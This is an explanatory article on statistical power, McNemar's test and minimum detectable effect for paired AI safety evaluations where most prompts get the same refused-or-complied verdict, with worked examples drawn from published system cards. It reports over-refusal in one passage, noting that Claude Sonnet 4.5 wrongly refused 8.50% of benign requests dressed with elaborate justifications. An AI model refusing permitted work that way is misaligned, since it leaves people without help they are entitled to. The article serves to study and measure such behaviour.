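# Statistical power and minimum detectable effect in safety evaluations where most prompts are answered the same way

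## What a paired safety evaluation measures

A paired safety evaluation gives an AI system the same prompts under two conditions and compares the results prompt by prompt. The conditions may differ in the model, the language, the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message) or the deployment scaffold (software that surrounds a model and gives it tools). A human or automated grader gives each response one of two verdicts, such as refused or complied, or safe or unsafe. Developers use these comparisons to find out whether a new model is less safe than the last one, or whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Korean.

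Current models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so most prompts receive the same verdict under both conditions. Evidence about which condition is safer comes almost entirely from the prompts whose verdicts differ, and an evaluation with thousands of prompts may contain only a few dozen of them.

### A thousand prompts in a two-by-two table

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 harmful prompts and wants to know whether an updated model refuses them as often as the current one. Condition A is the current model and condition B is the update. The evaluator sends each prompt to each model once, and a grader labels every response "refused" or "complied".

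| | B: refused | B: complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: refused** | 970 | 15 | 985 |
| **A: complied** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 975 | 25 | 1,000 |

The two verdicts on one prompt form a pair, which is concordant if the verdicts match and discordant if they differ. The table has 980 concordant pairs (970 prompts that both models refused and 10 that both answered) and 20 discordant pairs. The remaining quantities follow from these counts.

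| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of prompts | 1,000 |
| b, c | discordant pairs in each direction | 15 and 5 |
| d | all discordant pairs, b + c | 20 |
| ψ, the discordance rate | expected share of prompts whose verdict changes | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
| δ, the difference | change in the safety rate between the conditions | 98.5% − 97.5% = 1 point |
| θ, the split | share of discordant pairs in the more common direction | 15 / 20 = 0.75 |

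Twenty of the thousand verdicts changed. Fifteen went from refused to complied and five went the other way, a net change of ten prompts, so the refusal rate fell by one point. In general, δ = ψ(2θ − 1), where δ is the fall in the refusal rate, ψ is the share of prompts whose verdict changed (the discordant pairs), and θ is the share of those that went from refused to complied. Here that gives 2% × 0.5 = 1 point. Since 2θ − 1 is at most 1, δ can never exceed ψ. With 20 discordant pairs, the largest possible difference is two points, which would require all 20 to change in the same direction.

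If an evaluator publishes only the two refusal rates, readers cannot work out how many pairs were discordant. Suppose the current model refused 98.5% of 1,000 prompts and the update refused 97.5%. There could be as few as 10 discordant pairs, split 10 to 0, if the update answered every prompt that the current model answered. There could be as many as 40, split 25 to 15, if no prompt was answered by both models. The difference in refusal rates is one percentage point in both cases, but the evidence that the update is less safe is far stronger in the first.

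### From these prompts to the prompts nobody tested

The update refused ten fewer of these 1,000 prompts. That count has no uncertainty, so an evaluator who cared only about these prompts would have nothing to test. A test is useful for drawing conclusions about prompts outside the set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states the assumption this requires, that the questions in an evaluation are a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. A different draw would have produced somewhat different counts. The evaluator wants to know the population values of ψ, δ and θ, and the 2%, 1 point and 0.75 in the table are estimates of them.

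Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Miller therefore splits each score into a long-run mean for the question and a random remainder. Because of this randomness, a statistical test would still be useful on a fixed set of prompts, but its conclusion would apply only to that set.

Prompt sets are seldom random samples of any population. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6 (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic generated synthetic prompts for each area of its usage policy and then rewrote them in several styles. The most natural population for such a set is every prompt that the same procedure could have produced. A significance test can't show whether a result also holds for the requests that users actually send.

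The null hypothesis is that the safety rate in the population is the same under both conditions, so δ = 0 and a discordant pair is equally likely to favor either condition. McNemar's test, the standard test for this kind of table, rejects the null hypothesis when the discordant pairs split more unevenly than chance would plausibly produce. The evaluator sets the significance level, α, in advance. It is the accepted probability of declaring a difference when there is none, and is usually 5%.

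Power is the probability that the planned test rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a stated size exists. Suppose the population values matched the example, with 2% of verdicts changing and three quarters of those changes towards compliance. If the evaluator drew a new set of 1,000 prompts and tested at the 5% level, the test would reject the null hypothesis only a little more than half the time. The rest of the time, the evaluator would report "no significant difference" despite a real one-point loss of safety.

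The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest difference that the planned test would detect with a stated power. The power is usually set at 80%, which means the test would miss a real difference of that size one time in five. For 1,000 prompts and a discordance rate of 2%, the MDE is about 1.3 points, which corresponds to 16 or 17 of the expected 20 discordant pairs differing in the same direction. The one-point fall in the example is smaller than the MDE.

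Miller shows that giving two models the same prompts reduces the variance of the estimated difference when the models tend to do well or badly on the same questions, and he recommends the paired analysis wherever it is practicable. In the example, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far the estimate typically lands from the population value) is 0.45 points. If the evaluator had given each model a separate set of 1,000 prompts, it would have been 0.63 points, and the evaluator would have needed about twice as many prompts per model to match the paired design.

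### Why the two verdicts usually agree

A harmful prompt is discordant when exactly one of the two conditions produces an unsafe response. The proportion of discordant prompts, ψ, therefore cannot be larger than the sum of the two failure rates or smaller than the difference between them. When both rates are very low, nearly every pair must be concordant, which is the main reason most prompts are answered the same way.

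On standard prompts, the share of verdicts that differ between two models is often tiny. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts that a model answers without facilitating the harm. This is slightly broader than a refusal rate, since a safe redirection also counts. Its baseline evaluation used 6,000 handwritten prompts and covered seven languages. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 99.64% on the harmful requests, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 99.69%. Their verdicts can have differed on at most 0.67% of these prompts, the sum of the two failure rates. The company described the evaluations as saturated and said this limited their usefulness for uncovering changes in behaviour.

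Later cards report lower figures. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic gives rates between 95.86% and 97.71% for six models without a system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, gives 96.34% for that model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, gives 94.67%. Anthropic revises its prompts between releases, so these figures do not establish a steady decline. It also describes its grading in the September card as deliberately conservative, since many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. Even at the lowest rate, about 19 responses in 20 were harmless.

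The published rates limit the possible values of ψ for several comparisons, if both figures in each row come from the same prompts.

| Comparison | Harmless response rates | Lowest and highest possible ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, baseline prompts | 99.64%, 99.69% | 0.05% to 0.67% |
| Opus 4.6, English and Arabic | 99.11%, 99.87% | 0.76% to 1.02% |
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, no system prompt | 96.34%, 97.46% | 1.12% to 6.20% |
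| Fable 5.1, without and with the system prompt of the consumer product | 94.67%, 99.53% | 4.86% to 5.80% |

All of these figures come from one developer grading its own models on single requests. Longer and more complicated tests leave more room for verdicts to change. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that Opus 5 without a system prompt behaved appropriately throughout in only 69% of cases. On malicious tasks that involved operating a computer, Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%, but the set was small, with only 112 tasks.

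The choice of prompts also contributes to agreement. A test set of flagrantly harmful and obviously innocent requests contains few that two reasonable systems would answer differently. Obscuring the harmful intent does not necessarily produce more disagreement. Anthropic built a harder set for Opus 4.6 by making harmful requests less explicit. One prompt that openly described recruiting vulnerable teenagers for sex work became a question about finding young people without family support and managing their "relocation". Opus 4.6 still gave harmless responses 99.18% of the time. Anthropic also made the benign requests harder by adding elaborate justifications, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused 8.50% of these, compared with only 0.04% for Opus 4.6. A set that separates two older models well may therefore be useless for comparing two newer ones.

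Finally, the two conditions often have much in common. If only the language or the system prompt differs, the same trained model produces both responses, so what it learned about a request tends to carry over. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even across unrelated models. Using the same model does not guarantee agreement, though. In the last row of the table, which concerns a single model, adding a system prompt changed about one verdict in twenty.

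Two responses can also receive the same verdict and still differ greatly. Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 5 often gave longer and more detailed answers than Opus 4.8, sometimes with more operational detail than the reviewers wanted. Yes-or-no grading captures this difference only when it is large enough to change the verdict.

### How small a change matters

Before running anything, the evaluator has to decide how small a change the evaluation must be able to detect, which statistics cannot determine. Two of the published comparisons show what can happen when the number of prompts is badly matched to the size of difference that matters.

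The harder set for Opus 4.6 had 140,000 prompts, half of them harmful. On the harmful half, Opus 4.5 scored 99.28% and Opus 4.6 scored 99.18%. Anthropic reported that this gap was statistically significant, "particularly due to the large number of samples involved", and that a qualitative review found no meaningful difference in safety.

Anthropic ran a set of 300 harmful prompts about elections on five models without a system prompt, and four of them, including Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, scored 100%. A comparison of those two therefore has no discordant pairs. But if their verdicts differed on 1% of prompts in the population, a random sample of 300 would still contain no differences about one time in twenty. The set is too small to rule out a fall of one percentage point in the score with much confidence.

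Whether a one-point fall is worth detecting depends on what the unsafe responses contain and how many such requests the system will receive. In the example, the fall from 98.5% to 97.5% means that compliance rose from 15 harmful requests per thousand to 25, an increase of two thirds. A developer might reasonably accept that increase if the responses are mildly offensive jokes, but even a tenth of it could be too much if they are instructions for making a weapon. A developer who would delay a release over a one-point fall needs an evaluation with an MDE of one point or less. The 1,000 prompts in the example are too few, because they give an MDE of about 1.3 points.

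## Why only the prompts whose verdict changed enter the test

McNemar's test compares the 15-to-5 split in the 1,000-prompt example with what a fair coin would produce in 20 tosses. The calculation uses neither the 980 prompts with matching verdicts nor the total of 1,000.

### From equal refusal rates to a fair coin

Write π_b for the probability that a prompt from the population gets a refusal under A and compliance under B, and π_c for the probability of the reverse. The refusal rate under A is the probability that both conditions refuse, plus π_b. The refusal rate under B is that same joint probability plus π_c. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves

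δ = π_b − π_c.

Under the null hypothesis δ = 0, so π_b = π_c. A discordant pair then has probability π_b / (π_b + π_c) = 1/2 of having gone from refused to complied. If the prompts are independent draws, the number that went that way, b, follows a binomial distribution once d is known:

P(b = k, given d) = C(d, k) / 2^d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of d. The number of prompts, n, has dropped out. It drops out because the probability of the whole table is a product of two terms. The probability that d of the n prompts are discordant depends only on ψ, and the probability that b of those d went from refused to complied depends only on θ. Since δ = ψ(2θ − 1), the null hypothesis amounts to θ = 1/2, and the concordant pairs carry no information about θ.

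If switching between conditions A and B has no effect, a changed verdict is equally likely to go in either direction, even when a model's answers vary from run to run. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of clinical AI agents, gives the argument. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability p under either condition. The chance of a refusal under A and compliance under B is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is (1 − p)p. These are equal for any p, so one run per condition is enough for a valid test.

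The same paper points out that a count of changed verdicts doesn't show whether safety improved or worsened, and that a test of direction can miss opposing changes that cancel out. If a new system prompt made a model safer on some weapons questions and less safe on an equal number of self-harm questions, the overall safety rate would stay the same, so McNemar's test would usually show no significant difference.

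### The p-value for 15 against 5

The two-sided exact p-value is the probability that 20 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5. Five or fewer heads can occur in 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 = 21,700 ways out of 2^20 = 1,048,576, a probability of 0.0207. Doubling this to include 15 or more heads gives p = 0.041, just under the usual 5% level.

A 15-to-5 split gives p = 0.041 whether the evaluation has 100 prompts or 100,000. The refusal rate fell by ten percentage points in the smaller evaluation and by a hundredth of a point in the larger one, but the evidence that it fell at all is equally strong. The SAS documentation page *Analyses in the PAIREDFREQ Statement* describes McNemar's test as a test of a single proportion against 0.5, with a sample size equal to the number of discordant pairs, which here are the 20 prompts whose verdict changed.

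*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a smaller example, in which two methods attempt the same 20 problems. The new method solves eight that the old one got wrong and fails on one that the old one got right. The other 11 don't enter the test because both methods had the same result on them. An 8-to-1 split gives p = 0.039. The difference between the methods is 35 points here. With the same split among 10,000 safety prompts, the difference would be 0.07 points, but the p-value would be the same.

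How uneven the split must be depends on d. The table gives the least uneven split that the exact test rejects at the 5% level.

| Discordant pairs (d) | Least uneven split that rejects | Net change in prompts | Difference if n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 8 | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 | 1.0 points |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 16 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 22 | 2.2 points |

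The net change needed for significance grows roughly as twice the square root of d, the number of prompts whose verdict changed. A net loss of ten refusals is therefore significant when 20 verdicts changed, but far from it when 100 did.

### Five changed prompts can never reject

The strongest possible result is one in which all d changes go in the same direction. A fair coin produces d heads with probability 1/2^d and d tails with the same probability, so the two-sided exact p-value is 2^(1−d). With five changes it is 0.0625, and with six it is 0.031. At the 5% level, an evaluation with five or fewer discordant pairs can't reject the null hypothesis whatever the pairs show. (A stricter significance level, such as a correction for multiple tests imposes, raises the minimum above six.)

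*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared how often human and AI judges noticed deliberate flaws in recordings. The comparison had 48 cells, with at most eight clips in each. An analysis that ignored the pairing flagged seven cells as showing a difference. Only two of them remained significant under the exact McNemar test, and in both the discordant clips split 8 to 0. The cells that did not reach significance included some in which all five discordant clips favored the same judge. The paper treats these as misses by an underpowered test, not as evidence that the judges agree.

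*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) applies this minimum to an evaluation of controllers, which are programs that use a confidence signal to decide whether to replace a language model's first answer. Each controller attempted 60 arithmetic problems and 60 household tasks in a text simulation, and Sethi compared its results with the model's unaided answers on the same tasks. Six changes in the same direction out of 60 are 10%, so Sethi put the smallest effect the design could detect at 10 percentage points.

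That figure is the smallest observed difference that can reach significance. Sethi calculates that a true improvement of five points would produce the necessary six changes in 7.9% of samples of 60 tasks if no task changed for the worse. A true improvement of ten points would reach significance only 56% of the time, so the design's MDE is higher than that minimum, at about 13 points by the same calculation. Sethi estimates that reliably detecting a five-point improvement would have taken 157 tasks per benchmark.

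The limit was tighter on the arithmetic problems. A separate check of 60 of the model's unaided answers found only four errors. A controller that replaces only wrong answers could have corrected at most four, and four corrections with no new errors give p = 0.125. Sethi concludes that even a perfect controller could not have produced a significant result, and recommends counting the baseline errors before running the experiment.

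The same check applies to safeguards. Suppose a developer adds a filter that can only turn unsafe responses into safe ones, and the unfiltered model gave unsafe responses to four prompts out of 5,000. Even making all four safe would not be a statistically significant improvement, so the developer would need prompts on which the unfiltered model fails more often.

### Versions of the test

McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, did not use the exact binomial sum. Under the null hypothesis b has mean d/2 and variance d/4, so (b − c)/√d is approximately a standard normal variable when d is large. Its square, (b − c)²/(b + c), is the chi-squared form that most textbooks give. Statisticians have since added several alternatives:

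- The continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between b and c before squaring, which brings the result close to the exact p-value.
- The mid-p version takes the exact two-sided p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split. For 15 against 5, this is 0.041 − 0.015 = 0.027 before rounding.
- The paired bootstrap draws n prompts with replacement from the evaluation thousands of times, recomputes the difference each time, and checks how often it falls on the other side of zero.

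The p-values below come from applying each formula to the 15-to-5 example and to a 5-to-0 split, with n = 1,000 for the bootstrap.

| Version | p for 15 to 5 | p for 5 to 0 | Fewest changes, all one way, that reject at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.041 | 0.063 | 6 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.044 | 0.074 | 6 |
| Mid-p | 0.027 | 0.031 | 5 |
| Chi-squared | 0.025 | 0.025 | 4 |
| Paired bootstrap | 0.028 | 0.013 | 4 |

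The exact test's false-alarm rate never exceeds the stated significance level, but it is usually well below it. With eight discordant pairs, for instance, a 7-to-1 split has p = 0.07, so at the 5% level the test rejects the null hypothesis only when all eight verdicts change in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The test is therefore much stricter than the evaluator intended, and it misses more real differences as a result.

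In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs), success rate and association within pairs. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) ran simulations with 500 pairs and included the bootstrap. Both used a nominal significance level of 5%, and Kotawala set the true differences so that the standard formula predicted 80% power.

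| Version | Mean and highest false-positive rate (Fagerland and colleagues) | Largest departure from 5% (Kotawala) | Median power (Kotawala) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.01%, 3.67% | 1.1 points | 76% |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.90%, 3.57% | 1.1 points | 76% |
| Mid-p | 3.49%, 4.95% | 0.8 points | 79% |
| Chi-squared | 4.30%, 5.37% | 0.9 points | 79% |
| Paired bootstrap | not included | 0.9 points | 79% |

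The five versions look nearly interchangeable in Kotawala's results, but those results don't cover the case that matters most here, when few pairs are discordant. The simulated models were right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, so with 500 pairs, even the setting with the most agreement should yield more than 40 discordant pairs on average. The calculations by Fagerland and colleagues use small samples, but they are more relevant to a safety evaluation because the behavior of these tests depends mainly on d, the number of discordant pairs. Their scenarios run from almost no discordant pairs to about 50, and an evaluation with thousands of prompts often has a number in that range.

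They recommend mid-p, or the chi-squared version if an evaluator can accept a false-positive rate that is often slightly above 5%, and advise against ever using the exact or continuity-corrected versions. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and mid-p needed 43. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends mid-p for yes-or-no data in small AI evaluations.

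Some papers still follow a traditional rule, which is to use the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and an approximation for 25 or more. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) applies this rule with the continuity-corrected version as the approximation, so it uses one of the two most conservative tests whatever the value of d.

#### Why the bootstrap misleads when few verdicts change

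Bootstrap resamples contain only changes that the evaluation observed. If all d changes went in one direction, the difference in a resample is zero only when the resample misses every changed prompt. With many prompts, this happens with probability of about e^(−d), so the two-sided bootstrap p-value is about 2e^(−d), whereas the exact one is 2 × 2^(−d). The bootstrap value therefore shrinks faster as d grows. For six changes, it is 0.005 instead of 0.031, about six times too small.

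On the household tasks in Sethi's study, a controller that sampled several answers and took the most common one gained four tasks and lost none. The 95% bootstrap interval for its improvement ran from 1.7 to 13.3 points, although the exact p-value for four gains and no losses is 0.125. The interval excludes zero because only about 1.6% of resamples would miss all four changed tasks, and a 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5%. Sethi called the improvement a hypothesis for a larger study, and four changed tasks can't support a stronger claim.

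*Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, avoided the problem by using the exact test for its yes-or-no outcomes. Across 114 comparisons on a set of questions about emails, the median number of discordant pairs was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than ten. The paper describes the bootstrap as anti-conservative at such low counts, meaning it rejects the null hypothesis too often.

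#### Which version to choose

Mid-p is the best default when d is small because it recovers most of the power that the exact test loses. However, its false positive rate can exceed 5% for particular values of d. A 5-to-0 split has a mid-p value of 0.031, so the test rejects, but a fair coin would produce such a split, in one direction or the other, in 6.25% of evaluations with exactly five discordant pairs. The rate stays below 5% in the calculations by Fagerland and colleagues because they average over all the values of d that an evaluation might have produced. That average is the appropriate rate for an evaluator who picks a test before seeing any results. The exact test is the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee that holds for every value of d, though it has less power.

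In a safety evaluation, missing a drop in a model's safety is often worse than raising a false alarm, which is another reason to prefer mid-p. It is better to keep the bootstrap for graded scores, where Kotawala recommends it.

Even when hundreds of verdicts change, the versions of the test can in rare cases lead to different conclusions. Kotawala compared two open models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249, a difference of 0.46 points. The chi-squared and mid-p versions both give a p-value of 0.049, the exact version gives 0.054, and the bootstrap interval includes zero. The evidence is the same in every case, so which side of 0.05 the p-value falls on should barely change a reader's confidence in gemma's lead. An evaluator who chose the version after seeing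 these results could report either conclusion, so the plan should specify the version along with α.

### What the agreeing prompts contribute

The test uses only the 20 prompts, out of 1,000, on which the verdict changed. Both models refused the other 980, which is evidence that both are safe on those prompts, so leaving these results out of the test may seem wasteful.

Prompts on which both models give the same verdict are uninformative only about the direction of the difference. A prompt that both models refuse adds equally to both refusal rates, so it doesn't help show which model refuses more often. Fagerland and colleagues also examined a more elaborate exact test that does use these concordant pairs, by considering every table that n pairs could have produced. Including them made almost no difference to the result. In a study of 161 cancer patients where the discordant pairs split 16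 to 6, the p-value was 0.034, compared with 0.035 for the mid-p test. Both tests needed 43 pairs on average to detect the 25-point difference.

The agreeing prompts greatly affect the size of the difference, because each additional one lowers both the observed difference, (b − c)/n, and its maximum, d/n. The approximate standard error of the estimate, √(d − (b − c)²/n)/n, also depends on n. The results for a 15-to-5 split are as follows.

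| Prompts (n) | Exact p-value | Observed difference | Approximate 95% interval | Largest observed difference possible with d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 10 points | 1.5 to 18.5 points | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 1 point | 0.1 to 1.9 points | 2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.01 points | 0.001 to 0.019 points | 0.02 points |

A reader who saw only the p-value would treat the three evaluations alike. A developer would probably hold back the model in the first row but might well release the one in the last, where the 99,980 prompts with unchanged verdicts show that any loss of safety is small. If an evaluator publishes b, c and n, readers can calculate both the p-value and the interval.

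## Calculating the minimum detectable effect and the number of prompts

The counts b and c are known only after an evaluation has run, so an evaluator planning one has to use expected values. Given α, the power, and assumptions about the discordance rate and the split, one formula gives the number of discordant pairs the test needs, another gives the number of prompts, and a third gives the MDE for a prompt set of fixed size.

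### Discordant pairs needed for a given split

Suppose D verdicts change, and each change goes in the more common direction with probability θ. The net change, b − c, then averages D(2θ − 1), with a standard deviation of 2√(Dθ(1 − θ)). If the two conditions were equally safe, it would average zero with a standard deviation of √D, and the test would reject once the net change exceeded about z_α/2√D in either direction. To reach the planned power, the average has to lie z_β standard deviations beyond that threshold. Solving for D gives

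D = (z_α/2 + 2z_β√(θ(1 − θ)))² / (2θ − 1)².

Here z_α/2 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, which is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. Similarly, z_β is the value it exceeds with probability β, the accepted chance of missing the difference, and equals 0.84 for 80% power. D rises steeply as the split approaches even, because the denominator shrinks towards zero.

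| Split (θ) | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discordant pairs needed (D) | 783 | 194 | 85 | 47 | 29 | 20 | 10 |

For the running example, where three quarters of the changes are towards compliance, D = (1.96 + 0.73)² / 0.25 = 28.9, which rounds up to 29 pairs.

The same calculation gives the number of flips needed to detect a biased coin. Ford's *Getting started with the pwr package*, a guide to power calculations in the R programming language, shows that it takes about 85 flips to detect a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, which matches the table.

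The formula relies on a normal approximation, so the exact test needs slightly more discordant pairs than the formula gives. With 29 pairs, the exact test rejects when the split is 21 to 8 or more uneven, and it has only 71% power against a true three-to-one split. With 30 pairs, it rejects at 21 to 9, and its power rises to 80%. The mid-p test rejects at 20 to 9 with 29 pairs, which gives it 83% power. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, also gives a requirement of about 30 pairs for the exact test.

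Its designers used that figure to size their test for unequal refusals. They raised the number of prompt pairs from 30 to 50 because 30 would have revealed only extreme one-sidedness. Even with 50, the test could detect a three-to-one split only if at least 60% of the pairs were discordant. If 30% are discordant, the exact test has 15 pairs and reaches 80% power only when the split is about 84 to 16 or more extreme.

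### From discordant pairs to prompts

Dividing D by the discordance rate gives a first estimate of the number of prompts. For ψ = 2%, it is 28.9 / 0.02, or about 1,450. This treats the number of discordant pairs as if it were certain to equal its expected value, but 1,450 prompts might easily produce 22 or 36 of them. A formula that Connor published in 1987, and which SAS documents for its power calculator, allows for that variation:

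n = (z_α/2√ψ + z_β√(ψ − δ²))² / δ².

Each prompt contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the net change. The standard deviation of that contribution is √ψ if the two conditions are equally safe, and √(ψ − δ²) if they differ by δ. For ψ = 2% and δ = 1 point, with both written as proportions, n = (0.2772 + 0.1187)² / 0.0001, or about 1,570 prompts.

SAS also offers Miettinen's 1968 formula, which gives about 1,480 prompts here. SAS describes this formula as slightly more accurate than Connor's but prone to underestimating the required sample size, and Connor's as slightly conservative. The two results differ by about 90 prompts, so an evaluator loses little by using the larger one.

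An evaluator can also calculate power exactly by computing it for each possible number of discordant pairs and taking the average weighted by probability. For 1,570 prompts in the running example, this gives a power of about 81% for mid-p and 77% for the exact test. Connor's formula is therefore about right for mid-p, but the exact test would need about 1,700 prompts.

When δ is small, ψ − δ² is almost the same as ψ. The two square roots in Connor's formula can then be merged, and since (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85, the result is

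n ≈ 7.85ψ / δ², or equivalently MDE ≈ 2.8√(ψ/n).

For 1,000 prompts and ψ = 2%, this gives an MDE of 1.25 points (rounded to 1.3 in the opening example). Because n is under a square root, halving the MDE takes four times as many prompts.

The numbers of prompts in the table come from Connor's formula and the MDEs come from the quick formula, both with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. These calculations are for a known ψ, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate it, which the next section covers.

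| Discordance rate (ψ) | Prompts to detect a three-to-one split (difference it represents) | Prompts to detect a one-point difference | MDE with 1,000 prompts | MDE with 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6,280 (0.25 points) | impossible | none | 0.28 points |
| 1% | 3,140 (0.5 points) | 780 | 0.9 points | 0.40 points |
| 2% | 1,570 (1 point) | 1,570 | 1.3 points | 0.56 points |
| 5% | 630 (2.5 points) | 3,920 | 2.0 points | 0.89 points |
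| 10% | 310 (5 points) | 7,850 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 155 (10 points) | 15,700 | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |

### Why rarer disagreement can mean more prompts or fewer

In the table, as disagreement becomes rarer, the number of prompts needed to detect a three-to-one split rises, but the number needed to detect a one-point difference falls. This is because the first calculation holds the ratio of the split constant, while the second holds the size of the difference constant.

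If the split stays the same, the test needs the same number of discordant pairs however rare they are, so the number of prompts is proportional to 1/ψ. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026) shows this in planning figures for a trial of surgery for childhood glaucoma. With the split fixed at 87.5%, a conventional fixed-size trial would need 82 patients at a discordance rate of 17.5%, 72 at 20% and 48 at 30%. Multiplying the number of patients by the discordance rate gives about 14.4 expected discordant pairs in each case.

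If the number of discordant pairs rises but the difference stays the same, the extra pairs are split evenly between the two directions and cancel out. They still add noise to the comparison.

Kotawala compared two pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and the results illustrate the effect of this noise. The models ranked second and third on a public leaderboard were 1.73 points apart, and detecting that gap would take 778 questions. The models ranked fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart, but detecting that gap would take 5,786 questions. The published figures imply that the first pair disagreed on about 3% of questions and the second pair on about 26%.

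When planning a safety evaluation, it is usually better to decide first how large a loss of safety matters, which fixes δ, and then estimate how much noise to expect. Schepers and colleagues stress that δ alone doesn't determine the power of McNemar's test. A plan with "80% power to detect one point" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the assumed value of ψ.

Easier prompts usually reduce both the discordance rate ψ and the difference δ, because δ can never exceed ψ. If the proportion of discordant pairs favoring each condition stays the same, power falls. Lowering ψ is therefore not in itself a reason to choose prompts on which the two conditions always agree.

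### When no difference is large enough to detect

The limit δ ≤ ψ also sets a minimum size for the evaluation. With 1,000 prompts and ψ = 0.5%, the quick formula gives an MDE of 0.63 points. But if only 0.5% of verdicts change, the difference can't be more than 0.5 points, so no possible difference would be detected with 80% power. The formula gives an impossible answer whenever 2.8√(ψ/n) > ψ, or when nψ, the expected number of discordant pairs, is below 7.85.

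The exact test gives almost the same number. In the most favourable case, every change goes in the same direction, and the test rejects once there are six changes. To have an 80% chance of getting at least six, the evaluator needs to expect about 7.9. Mid-p can reject with five, so the expected number has to be about 6.7.

An evaluator can therefore check a proposed prompt set by multiplying n by the likely discordance rate. If the result is less than about eight, the set is too small to detect a loss of safety, even if every discordant prompt changed for the worse. Anthropic's 300 election prompts would need a discordance rate of at least 2.6% to pass this check. At a rate of 0.5%, an evaluator would need at least about 1,600 prompts, and at 0.1% about 8,000. The evaluator would need more if some prompts changed for the better.

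The same calculation can show that a set is larger than necessary. The verdicts on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 can have differed on at most 1.54% of the 70,000 harmful prompts in Anthropic's harder set, because the two models' failure rates add up to 1.54%. Even at that maximum, the MDE would be 0.13 percentage points. About 1,200 prompts would have been enough to detect a difference of one percentage point.

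### How sizing goes wrong

Most general-purpose power calculators are designed for two separate groups, such as patients given a drug and patients given a placebo. Evaluators who use them for paired prompts can end up with too many or too few.

#### Treating the two conditions as separate groups

The formula for two independent groups doesn't account for both models receiving the same prompts. For detecting a fall from 98.5% to 97.5%, it gives a sample size of about 3,070 prompts per model instead of 1,570. When solved for the MDE with 1,000 prompts, it gives 1.75 points instead of 1.25.

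Kotawala compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models. The independent-groups formula required more questions in every case, with a median of 2.15 times as many and a maximum of 5.39 times. Using this formula by mistake wastes money but doesn't weaken the test, though it may lead an evaluator to decide that a worthwhile comparison is unaffordable.

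#### Halving the requirement by accident

An evaluator who has only an independent-groups calculator may try to correct its answer for pairing. The usual input to such a calculator is Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions, p_A and p_B:

h = 2 arcsin√p_A − 2 arcsin√p_B.

The correction is to multiply the result by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two conditions' verdicts on the same prompt. This works if the starting number is the sample size per group for a two-group comparison, 2 × 7.85 / h². The formula for comparing one group with a fixed value omits the 2 because it includes the random variation of only one condition, so starting from it gives about half the required number of prompts. A test planned for 80% power then has about 51%.

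Kotawala proves that the ratio approaches exactly one half as the difference shrinks, and gives an example with two models that answer 65% and 60% of questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.3. The correct number of questions is 1,028. His comparison of five formulas and programs gives these results:

| Formula or program | Number returned | After multiplying by 1 − ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's 1988 textbook | 736 | 515 |
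| G*Power 3.1 | 736 | 515 |
| pwr.2p.test in R | 736 | 515 |
| NormalIndPower in the Python package statsmodels | 1,471 | 1,030 |
| Kotawala's own llm_power | 1,028 (already paired) | not needed |

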